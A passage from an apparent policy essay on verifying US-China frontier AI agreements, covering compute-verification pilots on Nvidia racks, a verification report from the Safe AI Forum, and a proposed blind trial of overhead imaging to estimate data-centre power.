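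Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which followed the AI employees' letter of July 2026, describes two trials that are under way. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system repeats parts of a declared computation to check whether the results match. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

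On 24 November, American, Chinese and other researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) through the Safe AI Forum. They group the verification options into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

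A comparable trial of overhead imaging would be much cheaper. The owners of 20 data centres could give the sites' true IT power to a neutral referee, who would reveal the figures only after several teams had submitted estimates. Twenty sites would give the spread of the errors to within about 16%, which would place the 5% alarm for a 100 MW site between roughly 144 and 165 MW. The sites should include some with unusual cooling and some outside the United States, because those are most likely to show that the factor of 1.4 is too optimistic.
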